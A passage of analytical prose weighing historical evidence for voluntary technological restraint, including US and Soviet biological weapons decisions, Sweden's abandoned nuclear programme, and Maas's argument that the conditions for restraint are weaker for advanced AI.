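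Even the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which Bill Joy took as his model, is ambiguous evidence of restraint. The United States destroyed working weapons, which looks like real restraint. But it also had nuclear weapons, and Zilinskas cites biological weapons' lack of military usefulness as a reason for the decision. Some Soviet officers likewise thought that their country's growing nuclear strength made biological weapons unnecessary. They lost the argument, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme, even though the weapons had much the same military value for both countries.

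Secret violations also distort the record. In 1985, a historian could reasonably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a successful ban, while the Soviet Union was violating it on a huge scale. Some bans that appear successful today may also be failing in secret. Overlooking such violations makes the record look too favourable to a ban, while overlooking forgotten decisions makes it look too unfavourable, and nobody knows which error is larger.

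A case is strong evidence of restraint only if a government wanted the technology, could have built it, and stopped for reasons other than cost or poor performance. Few cases clearly meet all three conditions. Sweden comes close. It had a serious nuclear weapons programme, the necessary expertise and a powerful Soviet neighbour, but it gave up the option and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. However, it also had reason to hope the United States would help in a war, so it may have decided it did not need the bomb.

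Maas argues that his list should make people somewhat less pessimistic about restraint, though it doesn't show that restraint on advanced AI would be easy or wise. Countries have found it easier to abandon a technology on their own when it required long development with an uncertain payoff, had no profitable uses along the way, belonged to a single institution or was unpopular with the public. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI. Several companies already sell increasingly capable systems at a profit or in the hope of one, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to do more than cancel its own project.
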